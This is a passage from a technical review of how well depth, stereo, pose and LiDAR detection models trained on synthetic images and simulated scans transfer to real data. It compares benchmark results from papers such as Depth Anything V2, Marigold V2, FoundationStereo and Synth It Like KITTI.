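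A network trained on such labels learns the mistakes too. The first Depth Anything model learned from 1.5 million labelled real images, along with 62 million unlabelled ones. In a challenge on transparent and reflective surfaces, it put 53.5% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. For version 2, Yang and colleagues replaced all the labelled real images with 595,000 synthetic ones, and the score rose to 83.6% without any training on the challenge's data. (They also used a larger network to produce labels for the unlabelled images, so the synthetic labels may not deserve all the credit.)

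Another of their experiments tested the effect of the labels alone. They trained two models on the real images in the DIML dataset, one with the dataset's own depth labels and the other with labels predicted by their network trained on synthetic data. The second model had a lower error on all five benchmarks. On KITTI, its mean relative error (the difference between predicted and true depth, divided by the true depth) was 9.9%, compared with 12.2% for the first. Both models used the same images, so the real labels must have been worse than the predicted ones.

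Synthetic labels have faults too. Yang and colleagues chose five datasets for their precision, including IRS, but *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) leaves IRS out because its labels are inaccurate on transparent objects. In *Marigold V2* (2026), Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues found noise in the depth labels of HyperSim, a widely used set of rendered interiors. Where a thin object covers only part of a pixel, the label may be the depth of the object or of the background, depending on the renderer's random sampling.

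### Which backbones transfer from synthetic images

Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of depth model with different pre-trained backbones on their synthetic images. S, B, L and G stand for small, base, large and giant. The last row shows the first Depth Anything model, which used real labels, for comparison.

| Backbone and training data | KITTI error (%) | NYU error (%) | DIODE error (%) |
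|---|---|---|---|
| SynCLR-L, synthetic | 27.8 | 34.4 | 26.2 |
| BEiT-L, synthetic | 14.9 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| SAM-L, synthetic | 10.4 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| DINOv2-S, synthetic | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| DINOv2-L, synthetic | 8.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| DINOv2-G, synthetic | 7.5 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| DINOv2-L, real labels and unlabelled images | 7.6 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Models trained on the same synthetic images have KITTI errors ranging from 7.5% to 27.8%, depending on the backbone. The large DINOv2 model comes within about half a point of the reference model on all three benchmarks, even though the reference model was also trained on 62 million unlabelled real images.

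Yang and colleagues nevertheless did not release the synthetic-only model as their final model. The giant version has 1.3 billion parameters, which is too many for most applications, and smaller versions transferred poorly. The giant version also made errors on things that were rare in its training images. It placed clouds too close and gave a person's head a different depth from the body.

To solve this, they had the giant model predict depth for 62 million unlabelled real images, then trained the released models only on those predictions. This lowered the small model's KITTI error from 10.4% to 7.8% and the large model's from 8.1% to 7.4%. The giant model's KITTI error stayed at 7.5%, and it still correctly picked the nearer of two points 97.4% of the time on DA-2K, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built themselves.

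For the largest model, the real images fixed visible errors without improving the scores. The benchmarks may not measure such errors. For example, KITTI's true depths come from a LiDAR, which gets no return from the sky, so depth errors there don't affect a model's score.

Only the teacher meets the definition of simulation-only training, and its backbone puts it at level 4 on the scale of real-data use. The released models were trained on real images without measured depth.

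### Marigold and its successors

Marigold, introduced in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), is a depth estimator built from an image generator instead of a feature extractor. A generator that can produce convincing images of rooms must have learned a good deal about how rooms are laid out. Fine-tuning the generator, Stable Diffusion, on synthetic depth maps takes a couple of days on a single graphics card.

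Pavlovic and colleagues updated the method with Qwen-Image-Edit, a newer open model for editing images, and trained it on 74,000 images from HyperSim and Virtual KITTI. They convert each depth map into a greyscale picture for the editor to produce. If D is the depth of a pixel, and p and q are the 2nd and 98th percentiles of log D in that image, the grey value is 2(log D − p)/(q − p) − 1, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The training then has two stages:

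1. The network learns to turn a photograph into its depth picture in one pass. An extra loss pulls its internal features towards those that DINOv3, another pre-trained network, extracts from the true depth map.
2. Further training compares depths within blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. The network has to produce the right set of depths in each block, but not at exactly the right pixels, so noisy labels at thin edges do less harm.

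Their comparison includes the strongest recent models they found. All figures are relative errors in per cent.

| Model | Depth training images | KITTI | NYUv2 | ETH3D | DIODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (2024) | 62.6 million | 7.4 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| MoGe-2 (2025) | 8.9 million | 6.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| π³ (2026) | over 9 million | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Marigold (2024) | 74,000 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
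| Pixel-Perfect Depth (2025) | 125,000 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| FE2E (2026) | 71,000 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Marigold V2 (2026) | 74,000 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Marigold V2 has the lowest error on KITTI and ETH3D, while π³, whose training data include real indoor scans, is ahead on NYUv2 and DIODE. Marigold V2 was trained on Virtual KITTI, which copies scenes from KITTI, so its KITTI result makes it look somewhat better than it is, and ETH3D is a fairer test.

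The training-image column is also misleading because it omits the images the generator had already seen. When Pavlovic and colleagues applied their training losses to three generators, the average error over five benchmarks was 7.1% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.8% with FLUX.2 klein and 4.1% with Qwen-Image-Edit. The newer generators contributed at least as much to accuracy as any improvement in synthetic depth data could have.

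*Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation* (2026) describes its diffusion model as trained from scratch on synthetic depth alone, without Stable Diffusion. But according to Pavlovic and colleagues, the model uses features from pre-trained vision models, so it still depends on real photographs.

### The missing scale

None of these errors include mistakes in absolute scale. Depth Anything V2 and Marigold V2 predict depth only up to an unknown scale and shift, so evaluators find the scale and shift that best fit each prediction to the true depths before scoring it. A model can therefore get a perfect score by predicting that a truck is twice as far away as a car, even if its output doesn't show whether the car is 10 or 20 metres away. A vehicle can't make the same correction because it has no true depth map.

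A few real distance measurements can supply the scale. *Marigold-DC* (2024) uses sparse depth points to guide Marigold towards depths in metres. Pavlovic and colleagues fit a small set of extra weights to each image's sparse points over 100 steps, and reach a relative error of 1.6% on 150 KITTI frames. However, their method adapts to real data at test time, and their network is too slow for real-time use.

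Synthetic labels are in metres, so a developer can also try to teach a model scale in simulation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned metric versions of their model on HyperSim for indoor scenes and Virtual KITTI for outdoor ones, but they compare these with earlier models only by showing example images. *Zero-shot Monocular Metric Depth for Endoscopic Images* (2025) gives better evidence, reporting that fine-tuning depth models on synthetic images of surgical instruments improved their accuracy on most of the unseen real data.

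### Stereo matching

Stereo cameras avoid the problem of scale because their geometry is known. If the cameras have a focal length of f pixels and are B metres apart, a point that shifts by d pixels between the two images is at a distance of fB/d metres. The network only has to find d, the disparity, by matching each pixel in the left image to one in the right.

In *FoundationStereo*, Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025) rendered a million stereo pairs with random camera spacing, lighting and objects. They trained a first network, tested it on its own training images, and replaced the pairs where more than 60% of pixels were wrong with new renders. The discarded pairs were mostly impossible cases, such as a plain wall filling the view. They repeated the cycle twice.

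The table gives the share of wrong pixels on real images. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 2 pixels on Middlebury, 1 on ETH3D and 3 on KITTI. The second row comes from *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?* (Yan, Raistrick and Deng, 2025), and the last from *TRUST-Stereo* (2026), which describes a fast network.

| Network and training data | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 |
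|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo, Scene Flow | 12.6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| RAFT-Stereo, 5,000 pairs by Yan and colleagues | 6.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| FoundationStereo, Scene Flow | 5.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| FoundationStereo, full training set | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| TRUST-Stereo, 1.4 million pairs | 6.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Scene Flow is an old synthetic dataset of about 40,000 stereo pairs, many showing random objects flying through space. Only one of its three parts shows driving, and Wen and colleagues rate the dataset's rendering and layouts as low in realism. Networks trained on it still get about 95% of KITTI's pixels right. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) also trains only on Scene Flow and reports a KITTI 2015 error that is 20% lower than an earlier network's 4.9%.

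FoundationStereo's full training set includes InStereo2K, about 2,000 real stereo pairs with measured depth, so its best scores are not quite simulation-only results. The version trained on Scene Flow uses no real stereo pairs, but it takes features from a frozen copy of Depth Anything V2 (level 4).

The clearest comparison with real training data is on the ETH3D test set, where Wen and colleagues entered FoundationStereo with and without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, 1.52% of its disparity estimates were off by more than one pixel, about six times the 0.26% with fine-tuning. Even so, the version without fine-tuning was competitive with nine other networks that were fine-tuned on ETH3D, which had error rates between 0.98% and 2.79%.

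That gap seems to have narrowed since. *WAFT-Stereo* (2026) reports first place on ETH3D's strictest measure, ahead of all public submissions, after training on 7.7 million synthetic pairs and no real ones. Its 1-pixel error is 81% below FoundationStereo's zero-shot error. If the baseline was 1.52%, that would be about 0.3%, close to the fine-tuned result. (According to *WAVE-Stereo* (2026), WAFT-Stereo also uses Depth Anything V2 as its backbone.)

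Several developers still add real images with predicted labels, as *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) does, but this may not be necessary. TRUST-Stereo beat other fast networks, including some trained with such images, on all six of its measures, though the networks differ in design as well as data.

A low KITTI error is good evidence that a network places nearby obstacles accurately, but much weaker evidence for distant ones, because the benchmark counts a pixel as correct if its disparity error is under 3 pixels. With two cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If the network estimates 4.5, it places the car at 78 metres, and the pixel still counts as correct. At 10 metres, the same 2.5-pixel error changes the estimated distance by only 80 centimetres.

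### What a stereo network needs from the simulator

Yan and colleagues changed one property of their simulated rooms at a time. For each version, they rendered 5,000 stereo pairs, trained RAFT-Stereo on them from random weights and tested it on real images. The tests included Booster, a benchmark with many transparent and shiny surfaces.

| Simulated scenes | Middlebury | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
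| Chosen settings | 6.6 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| No floating objects | 12.5 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| No furniture in the background | 8.4 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| Objects without materials | 9.0 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| Objects only of metal and glass | 8.4 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Realistic lighting | 6.9 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Narrow camera spacing only | 9.6 | 6.6 | 17.0 |

The most useful scenes were furnished rooms with chairs, plants and shelves floating in mid-air. The floating objects make the rooms less realistic but add far more edges at different depths. Lighting hardly mattered, though Yan and colleagues suspect the benchmarks vary too little in lighting to reveal a difference. On KITTI, removing every object's material worsened the result by only one point.

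Camera spacing in the training data had some of the largest effects. Training with only narrow spacing raised the error on full-resolution Middlebury images from 9.2% to 32.5%. A network trained without large disparities can't estimate them, however good the training images are. The ETH3D error rose from 3.9% to 14.1% when the training data had only wide spacing.

This is an unusually clean test because the network started from random weights, so no photographs influenced its features. However, Yan and colleagues chose their final settings by scores on the real benchmarks, so the dataset they built from these settings is at level 3. Training on it lowered the error on Middlebury by 28% compared with training on a combination of four older datasets.

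Optical flow is a related matching problem, in which a network finds how far each pixel has moved between two video frames. Its standard training images were even cruder, with flat pictures of chairs sliding over a background. Mayer and colleagues concluded from such data that realism is overrated. Yan and colleagues, who cite that study, agree that scattered objects help but not that realism is useless, because training with furnished rooms gave better results than training with empty ones on every benchmark. Matching is also harder in video than in stereo, because things can move in any direction or change shape, whereas the right match in stereo lies on the same image row.

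### Object pose

To pick up a known object, a robot needs the object's pose, meaning three numbers for position and three for rotation. The BOP challenge compares methods for estimating pose on real test images. It provides a 3D model of each object, so a simulator can render the test objects themselves, which removes much of the content gap.

*BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (2020) supplied 350,000 ray-traced training images of objects lying in physically plausible positions inside a cube with a random surface material. Earlier methods had mostly trained on "render & paste" images, which show objects at random positions on random backgrounds. Methods scored noticeably higher when trained on the ray-traced images. These images had both better lighting and more plausible object placement, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

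Adding real training images raised the scores further, but the fifth-best of the 26 methods had trained only on the ray-traced images, according to *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021). Most of the datasets have no real training images; *BOP Challenge 2022 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (2023) lists three that do. A ranking averaged over all the datasets therefore probably understates how much real images help on the datasets that have them.

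### A commercial detector and images of people

NVIDIA says its object detector for robots, *SyntheticaDETR*, was trained entirely in simulation and works zero-shot on real images. The model card lists mean average precision as the performance measure but gives no score, so a buyer can't tell from it how much accuracy the detector loses on real images. According to the card, the model can't accurately detect objects outside the classes it was trained on, and the entry for known risks is "N/A".

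The classes exclude people, and NVIDIA argues that because the synthetic training data contain no faces, skin colours or personal information, "unwanted bias is completely avoided". That argument addresses bias between groups of people in the images, but a detector can also work better on the kinds of household goods its designers modelled.

People are a weak point of general synthetic datasets. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained on the usual rendered rooms and streets can't be expected to handle a crowd, and their teacher model's difficulty with heads is consistent with this. One remedy is to build a simulator for people. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft used only synthetic data to train models that analyze faces in everyday photographs. The 3D model of the head determines the correct answer for some face tasks, such as depth,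 but others depend on convention because annotators have to agree on exactly where a jawline or the corner of a mouth is.

### Geometry, matching and pre-training as explanations

Training in simulation may work for these tasks because geometry determines their labels. A simulator would give the same distance to a wall as a perfect laser, whereas two annotators can disagree about where a half-hidden car ends. The DIML experiment supports this explanation and also shows that real labels are a weaker standard for depth than for detection. But exact labels are not enough, since real images still improved results on object pose, which is just as geometric.

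Stereo networks can also match two images without recognizing what they show. Both images show the same surface under the same light, so an unrealistic texture appears in both and remains easy to match. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' study, in which material and lighting had small effects on KITTI results. In road segmentation, by contrast, changing only the appearance of CARLA scenes changed the score by more than 8 points. Matching can't explain the monocular depth results, though, because there is no second image.

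Monocular depth models trained on synthetic images seem to work on real ones mostly because their backbones were pre-trained on real photographs. The same synthetic images produced a good or a useless model depending on the backbone. Pre-training on ordinary images also helps with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. *Depth AnyEvent* (2025) tested depth models trained on synthetic events and found that those starting from weights pre-trained on ordinary images transferred best to real recordings.

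Pre-training matters less in stereo. Wen and colleagues removed the Depth Anything features and two other components from a smaller training run, and the Middlebury error rose only from 1.97% to 2.48%. Letting training alter those features instead raised the error to 3.94%. In 2018, Tremblay and colleagues found the opposite for car detection, where freezing ImageNet features lowered the scores. It appears better to keep a modern depth model's features frozen when training on synthetic images.

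Pre-training alone doesn't explain the difference from road-scene detection either, because detectors and segmentation models use similar backbones and still lose accuracy. Monocular depth combines a strong backbone with labels that mean the same thing in simulation and reality. The scoring is also more lenient, because it uses a fitted scale and a 3-pixel threshold, so the tests may account for part of the apparent advantage over detection.

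### Glass, reflections and night

Glass is hard for depth networks, and its label is ambiguous because it can give the distance to the pane or to the surface behind it. HyperSim's labels give the distance to the pane, and Pavlovic and colleagues found that this biased their model towards nearer depths on glass. When they trained it further on synthetic labels for the surface behind the glass, the error on that dataset's validation images fell from 13.7% to 8.2%. Both kinds of label are geometrically correct, but a robot approaching a glass door needs the distance to the pane, while a car passing a bus shelter needs the distance to the person behind the glass.

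Yan and colleagues found that training a stereo network only on synthetic metal and glass gave the best Booster score but raised the ETH3D error from 3.9% to 5.0%. They removed the most transparent and most reflective materials from their generator because current networks couldn't learn them without getting worse on ordinary surfaces. *PromptStereo* (2026) still reports a large improvement on Booster from using more varied training data instead of Scene Flow alone. Wen and colleagues list the small number of transparent objects in their dataset as a limitation.

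Evidence on night and bad weather is limited. DA-2K has a category for fog, darkness, rain, snow, blur and overexposure. On it, the large Depth Anything model trained only on synthetic images was right 96.3% of the time, rising to 97.3% after it also learned from unlabelled real images. The small model gained more, going from 90.6% to 95.7%. But the test only asks which of two points is nearer, and in most pairs the predicted depths differed by more than a factor of three. It doesn't measure errors in distance, so a model could do well on it at night and still misjudge the distance to an unlit pedestrian by half.

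## LiDAR experiments that change one property of the simulation at a time

A LiDAR measures distance directly, so paint, shadows and sky affect its output far less than they affect a photograph. Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Synth It Like KITTI* that this could make LiDAR easier to simulate, because points sampled from the bare geometry of a scene might be enough to train a detector. Early results were poor, though. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, cite a 2019 test in which three detectors trained on CARLA scans reached an mAP of up to 87 on other CARLA scans but no more than 19 on KITTI.

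Both teams looked for the causes by changing one property of the simulated sensor, the scene or the labels and leaving the rest alone.

### How a simulated scan differs from a real one

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared light and measures the time t until it returns. The distance to the reflecting surface is ct/2, where c is the speed of light. Many vehicles carry a spinning LiDAR, which rotates a column of lasers about ten times a second. The sensor can also record the strength of each reflection, called its intensity (Huch, 2025, *LiDAR Domain Adaptation for Perception of Autonomous Vehicles*).

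Basic ray casting always gives the exact distance to the first surface. *Towards zero domain gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) describes most of what this leaves out.

| Property | Real spinning LiDAR | Basic simulated LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Beam pattern | Lasers at uneven angles, for better long-range coverage | Lasers at even angles |
| Lost pulses | No point when the reflection is too weak | A point from every ray that hits something |
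| Intensity | Depends on material, angle and distance | In CARLA, depends on distance alone |
| Glass | Much of the light passes through | The ray stops at the window |
| Echoes | One pulse can hit a leaf and the wall behind it, giving two points | One point per ray |
| Distance error | Usually centimetres, more on thin or very reflective objects | None |
| Motion | The scene moves during the scan | The scene is frozen |

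Pulses get lost because reflections weaken quickly with distance. For a target with a fixed cross-section, the received power is proportional to 1/R⁴ at distance R, so doubling the distance cuts the power to a sixteenth. Dark materials and surfaces at a shallow angle to the beam also send little light back.

A LiDAR scan becomes distorted if the vehicle carrying the sensor moves while the sensor turns. Software can correct for this because the vehicle measures its own motion. Other vehicles' movement also distorts the scan, but software can't correct for it in the same way because their motion is unknown. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres during a 0.1-second scan, so it can look stretched or squashed.

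### Eight versions of a simulated dataset

Marcus and colleagues drove a virtual car through nine CARLA maps and recorded about 15,000 scans, half of them for training. They randomised the traffic, the parked cars, the roadside clutter and the tilt of the sensor. They made eight versions of the dataset from these recordings and trained the same detector, Voxel R-CNN, on each. Voxel R-CNN divides space into small boxes called voxels and takes only LiDAR points as input, so it does not use the photograph-trained backbones that complicate most camera results.

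The table shows 3D AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7 and KITTI's moderate difficulty. The middle column shows results on simulated test scans of the same version, and the last column shows results on real KITTI scans without fine-tuning. All versions except the first use the smaller label boxes described below.

| Training data | AP on CARLA | AP on real KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Laser passes through glass, full-size boxes | 93.2 | 37.3 |
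| Laser passes through glass, smaller boxes | 89.5 | 62.8 |
| Laser stops at glass | 86.9 | 54.0 |
| Points sampled from a depth camera | 89.4 | 61.8 |
| Two optical centres | 89.6 | 64.3 |
| Two optical centres, with noise | 89.5 | 64.2 |
| Two optical centres, with lost pulses | 89.4 | 62.8 |
| Two optical centres, with intensity | 89.9 | 55.5 |
| Real KITTI scans | – | 82.9 |

Training on data from the best simulated sensor scores almost 19 points lower than training on real scans. The dataset that gives the highest score on CARLA gives the lowest on KITTI, so simulated test scores are a poor guide for choosing between the simulated datasets.

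The version with two optical centres copies the internal layout of KITTI's Velodyne scanner, which has two groups of lasers with different vertical fields of view. This puts more LiDAR points on distant objects and raises AP by 1.5 points. Marcus and colleagues report a single score for each version, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Why smaller label boxes helped

The first two rows of the table use identical point clouds. Changing only the label boxes changes AP on real data by more than 25 points.

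CARLA's boxes enclose the whole 3D model of a car, while a human annotator, who sees only the points on the rear and one side, may draw a tighter box. Marcus and colleagues imitated this by shrinking each dimension of a box by a + b × d, where d is the box's size in that dimension minus the extent of the points inside it. For length, they set a to 0.2 metres and b to 0.25, so a box 4.6 metres long whose points span 3.8 metres shrinks by 0.4 metres. They reduced width and height by less.

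Small errors in size matter because 3D overlap compounds the error in each dimension. If a predicted box has the right centre but is 13% too large in every dimension, its IoU is 0.69, just short of the threshold. In a camera image, which has only two dimensions, the same error gives an IoU of 0.78, and the detection counts as correct.

The results fit this explanation. The two models score almost the same on boxes in the camera image, with 80.8 for the model trained on full-size boxes and 80.7 for the one trained on smaller boxes. Their orientation scores are the same. The model trained on full-size boxes finds the cars and gets their direction right but draws the boxes too large.

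Human labelling may not be the only cause, however. Cars in CARLA may also be larger than cars in Karlsruhe, and the shrinking rule corrects for both causes. Marcus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two directly. They had already corrected a known fault that gives some CARLA vehicles the wrong box size, which rules it out as the cause. In digital twins, by contrast, objects can be too small or missing altogether.

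Marcus and colleagues also chose a and b "empirically", without describing the test they used. If they used KITTI scores to choose the values, the result is at level 3 on the scale of real-data use. They matched the spread of object positions and the average intensity to KITTI as well. Another dataset, with different cars and annotators, would probably need different values.

### Windows and intensity

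Letting the simulated laser pass through glass raised AP from 54.0 to 62.8. By default, CARLA's LiDAR treats each moving vehicle as a coarse shell made of a single material, so rays stop at the windows. A real pulse usually continues to the seats or out through the other side, which leaves holes in the car's outline. These holes are missing from training data made with closed shells. Marcus and colleagues rebuilt the shells with separate materials and let any ray that hit glass continue to the next solid surface.

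The depth-camera version supports this explanation. CARLA's depth images leave out transparent objects, so the windows are open in those images too. Training on points sampled from them, without a ray-casting LiDAR model, gave an AP of 61.8, which is almost as high.

Intensity had the opposite effect. It raised AP on CARLA's hard cases from 87.0 to 87.8 but lowered moderate AP on KITTI from 64.3 to 55.5. Intensity should be a useful cue, because number plates and other reflectors return very strong signals. Marcus and colleagues calculated it as I = B(N·L)ⁿ, where B is a brightness taken from the simulated camera image and scaled by random factors, N·L is the cosine of the angle between the beam and the direction the surface faces, and n is a random number from 0 to 8.

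The detector had apparently learned patterns that exist in the formula but not in real reflections. The version with lost pulses uses the same formula, but only to delete points with a negative result, and never gives the detector the values. A detector trained on that version scores 62.8 on KITTI, so most of the drop in score comes from giving the detector the values. Without them, it has to rely on shape, which the simulator reproduces mostly correctly.

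These results cover one class, one detector and one real dataset. Pedestrians have no windows to model, and the rule for shrinking car boxes may not suit cyclists. Marcus and colleagues also did not measure how much their randomised traffic and scenery contributed, because CARLA does not run the same way twice and comparable datasets are hard to produce. They suggest that sensor modelling matters more than randomisation, but their evidence is a weak comparison with CADET, an older system trained on CARLA that scored 29.4. CADET uses a different detector and also takes camera images as input.

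### The same race in simulation and reality

CARLA's streets differ from those of Karlsruhe, so part of the remaining 19 points could be a content gap. Huch and colleagues removed most of this kind of difference by simulating laps that driverless race cars had driven in Las Vegas during the 2022 Indy Autonomous Challenge. They replayed every car's logged GPS positions in a simulator with models of the track and the cars, so each real scan had a simulated counterpart with the other car in the same place. The simulated scans are at level 3 because the positions came from real labels.

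The experiments used 6,000 scans of each kind, two thirds of them for training. Two detectors were each trained five times on each set. PointRCNN works on individual points, and PointPillars groups points into vertical columns. Neither detector used intensity. The table shows the average AP on real test scans at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Training scans | PointRCNN | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
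| Real | 52.0 | 41.1 |
| Simulated | 38.2 | 13.4 |
| Simulated, with 2 cm of noise | 41.6 | 18.8 |
| Simulated, with 20% of points removed | 37.6 | 14.1 |

The gap of around 14 points reported in the abstract is for PointRCNN. PointPillars loses nearly 28 points, or two thirds of its score. Training on simulated scans is therefore much worse, even when their content is almost the same.

Box size can't explain this gap, because both datasets contain the same model of car. The gap grows at the more lenient threshold of 0.5, to 18 points for PointRCNN and 39 for PointPillars. Box position could explain some of it. The GPS and LiDAR clocks were not synchronised, so some of the real boxes are slightly misplaced, one by about 0.8 metres. If the real boxes tend to be off in the same direction, a detector trained on them learns this offset and gains an advantage on the real test scans.

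These labelling errors are more common at long range, which helps explain why PointRCNN's AP falls from 90.4 within 33 metres to 16.3 beyond 67 metres, even when it is trained on real scans. Between 33 and 67 metres, the simulated and real training sets gave almost the same AP. Huch and colleagues do not explain why the two sets gave different results only at close and long range.

In Huch and colleagues' test, adding noise to the simulated distances closed about a quarter of PointRCNN's gap and a fifth of PointPillars'. In Marcus and colleagues' test, noise made no difference. They argue that grouping points into voxels smooths out the noise, but PointPillars also groups points, and its absolute gain was larger than PointRCNN's. The amount of noise may also matter. Huch and colleagues used a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, which is realistic for a pulsed LiDAR. Marcus and colleagues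 used 0.1, which would be five times as much if the unit is metres.

Randomly removing points from the simulated scans did not help, even though the real scans had 13% fewer points on the other car. Real scans lose points in particular places, such as dark tyres, while random removal thins the whole car evenly. Removing more points at long range, to match the real distribution, gave almost the same result. The thinned scans had a smaller Chamfer distance (a common measure of similarity) to the real ones than the scans with added noise did, but training on the noisy scans produced better detectors.

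Most of the gap in this experiment has no identified cause. One possible cause is motion during the scan, which Huch and colleagues did not vary. Their LiDARs produced 20 scans a second and the cars reached 70 metres per second, so a car could travel up to 3.5 metres during one scan.

### Testing real-trained models in simulation

Manivasagam and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi did measure the effect of motion, but they took a driving system already trained for real roads and ran it on simulated scans, rather than training on simulated scans and testing on real ones. They wanted to find out whether simulation is a reliable way to test such a system.

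Manivasagam and colleagues made digital twins of twenty 20-second recordings from a California highway. They then ran the real and simulated scans through a system that detects vehicles, predicts their motion and plans a path. To measure detection agreement, they treated the detections on the real scan as the correct answers and calculated the average precision (AP) of the detections on the simulated scan. An AP of 1 means the two sets of detections are identical.

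| Simulated scan | Detection agreement | Difference between planned positions after 5 seconds (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.77 | 3.2 |
| Evenly spaced beams | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| Other vehicles frozen during the scan | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Vehicles replaced by purchased 3D models | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Lost pulses removed | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| Wrong distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Lost pulses removed and wrong distances corrected | 0.93 | 0.9 |

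Freezing the other vehicles caused by far the most disagreement. Each one stays at its end-of-scan position, so a fast car can be up to 3 metres from where the real LiDAR recorded it. Moving the box of a 4.5-metre car forward by 0.8 metres brings its IoU below 0.7. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the cars' positions rather than their distorted shapes. The position error would not necessarily affect training data in the same way, because a simulator can freeze a car and its label box in the same place.

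For the last three rows, the program used the real scan to delete simulated points with no real counterpart, replace wrong distances with the real ones, or do both. No simulator could do this for a new scene, so these rows show how much each kind of error matters rather than what current simulators can achieve.

Removing lost pulses slightly worsened agreement on its own but improved it once the distances were right. This may be why point removal did not help in the two training experiments, since a test that changes one property at a time can miss an effect that depends on another. Manivasagam and colleagues also copied extra echoes and stray points from the real scans. Adding either one alone raised agreement to about 0.8, even though echoes made up only about 5% of all points.

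Comparing only overall accuracy can be misleading, because two sets of detections can have similar AP but contain different mistakes. In the standard version, the system's AP against the labelled vehicles differed by less than 0.05 between real and simulated scans, even though detection agreement was only 0.77.

Iglesias, García and colleagues later also tested detectors trained on real scans on simulated scans from CARLA, in *Analysis of Point Cloud Domain Gap Effects for 3D Object Detection Evaluation*. They trained four detectors on nuScenes, then removed 10% of the points from the CARLA scans, shifted the rest by up to 5 centimetres along each axis and gave every point the same intensity. These changes raised TransFusion's mAP from 18.0 to 54.4 and CenterPoint's from 4.0 to 28.1. The scores of PointPillars and a fourth detector changed by less than one mAP point.

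Iglesias and colleagues made all three changes at once, so their test can't show which one helped. The change to intensity is a plausible candidate, because CARLA calculates intensity from distance alone, and a detector trained on real intensities would receive misleading values.

A detector can transfer well from real scans to simulated ones but poorly in the other direction. In Huch and colleagues' experiment, PointPillars trained on real scans scored 69.2 on real scans and 68.7 on simulated ones at a threshold of 0.5. When trained on simulated scans, it scored only 30.5 on real ones. Part of the reason may be that simulated scans are cleaner and therefore easier, which can hide the harm from testing on a different kind of scan than the detector was trained on.

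### Adding a small number of real scans

Marcus and colleagues also fine-tuned their simulation-trained detectors on about 400 real KITTI scans. The best detector's score rose from 64.3 to 81.6, 1.3 points below that of a detector trained on the full real set. The choice of simulated dataset then made little difference, with every detector scoring between 80.1 and 81.6. Even the detector trained on full-size boxes rose from 37.3 to 81.5, so a few hundred labelled scans were enough to correct its box sizes. A team that can label that many scans gains little from a more accurate simulated sensor.

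However, Marcus and colleagues did not train a detector on the 400 real scans alone, so it isn't clear how much the simulated data contributed to the score of 81.6. Fine-tuning on the full KITTI training set gave scores between 82.6 and 83.3, compared with 82.9 for training only on real scans, so simulated data added little when that many real labels were available.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) include the missing comparison in *JiSAM*. They trained TransFusion on about 7,000 labelled real scans from nuScenes and 80,000 simulated scans from CARLA, so this is not simulation-only training. The mAP covers all ten nuScenes classes.

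| Training data and method | mAP on nuScenes |
|---|---|
| 7,000 real scans | 60.2 |
| 7,000 real and 80,000 simulated scans, simply combined | 58.3 |
| Combined, with separate input layers | 62.3 |
| Combined, with separate input layers and alignment | 63.7 |
| Combined, with separate input layers, alignment and jitter | 64.0 |
| All labelled real scans | 64.5 |

Simply combining the two kinds of data made the detector worse than using the real scans alone. Chen and colleagues made three changes:

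1. They gave simulated and real scans separate input layers. The layer for real scans receives intensity, while the one for simulated scans doesn't, because CARLA's values carry no extra information. This raised mAP by 4 points, the largest gain of the three.
2. They sorted objects by class, direction and position around the vehicle, and kept a running average of the network's internal features for each group. Training then pulls the features of a simulated car towards the average for real cars in the same group, and the other way round.
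3. They added fresh random noise to each simulated point's distance and angles every time the network saw the scan. This "jitter" creates variety without taking up more disk space.

The method needs labels on 7,000 real LiDAR scans, roughly a quarter of the 28,000 or so labelled scans in the nuScenes training set. The abstract's figure of 2.5% is misleading because it is a share of all 280,000 or so scans in the set, most of which are unlabelled, since nuScenes labels only two scans per second. Training on the 7,000 scans alone reaches 93% of the full score, and simulation adds less than 4 points.

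Chen and colleagues also tested whether the detector could learn a class from simulation alone, by removing all motorcycle labels from the real scans but keeping the simulated motorcycles. The detector reached an AP of about 16 on real motorcycles. With real motorcycle labels, TransFusion reached 62 in Iglesias and colleagues' somewhat different set-up. An AP of 16 is far too low to support Chen and colleagues' claim that their result can "significantly guarantee safety" in rare cases. Motorcycles may have transferred so poorly because CARLA has few models of them and a LiDAR records few points on something so small.

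## A blind competition for LiDAR detectors trained on digital twins

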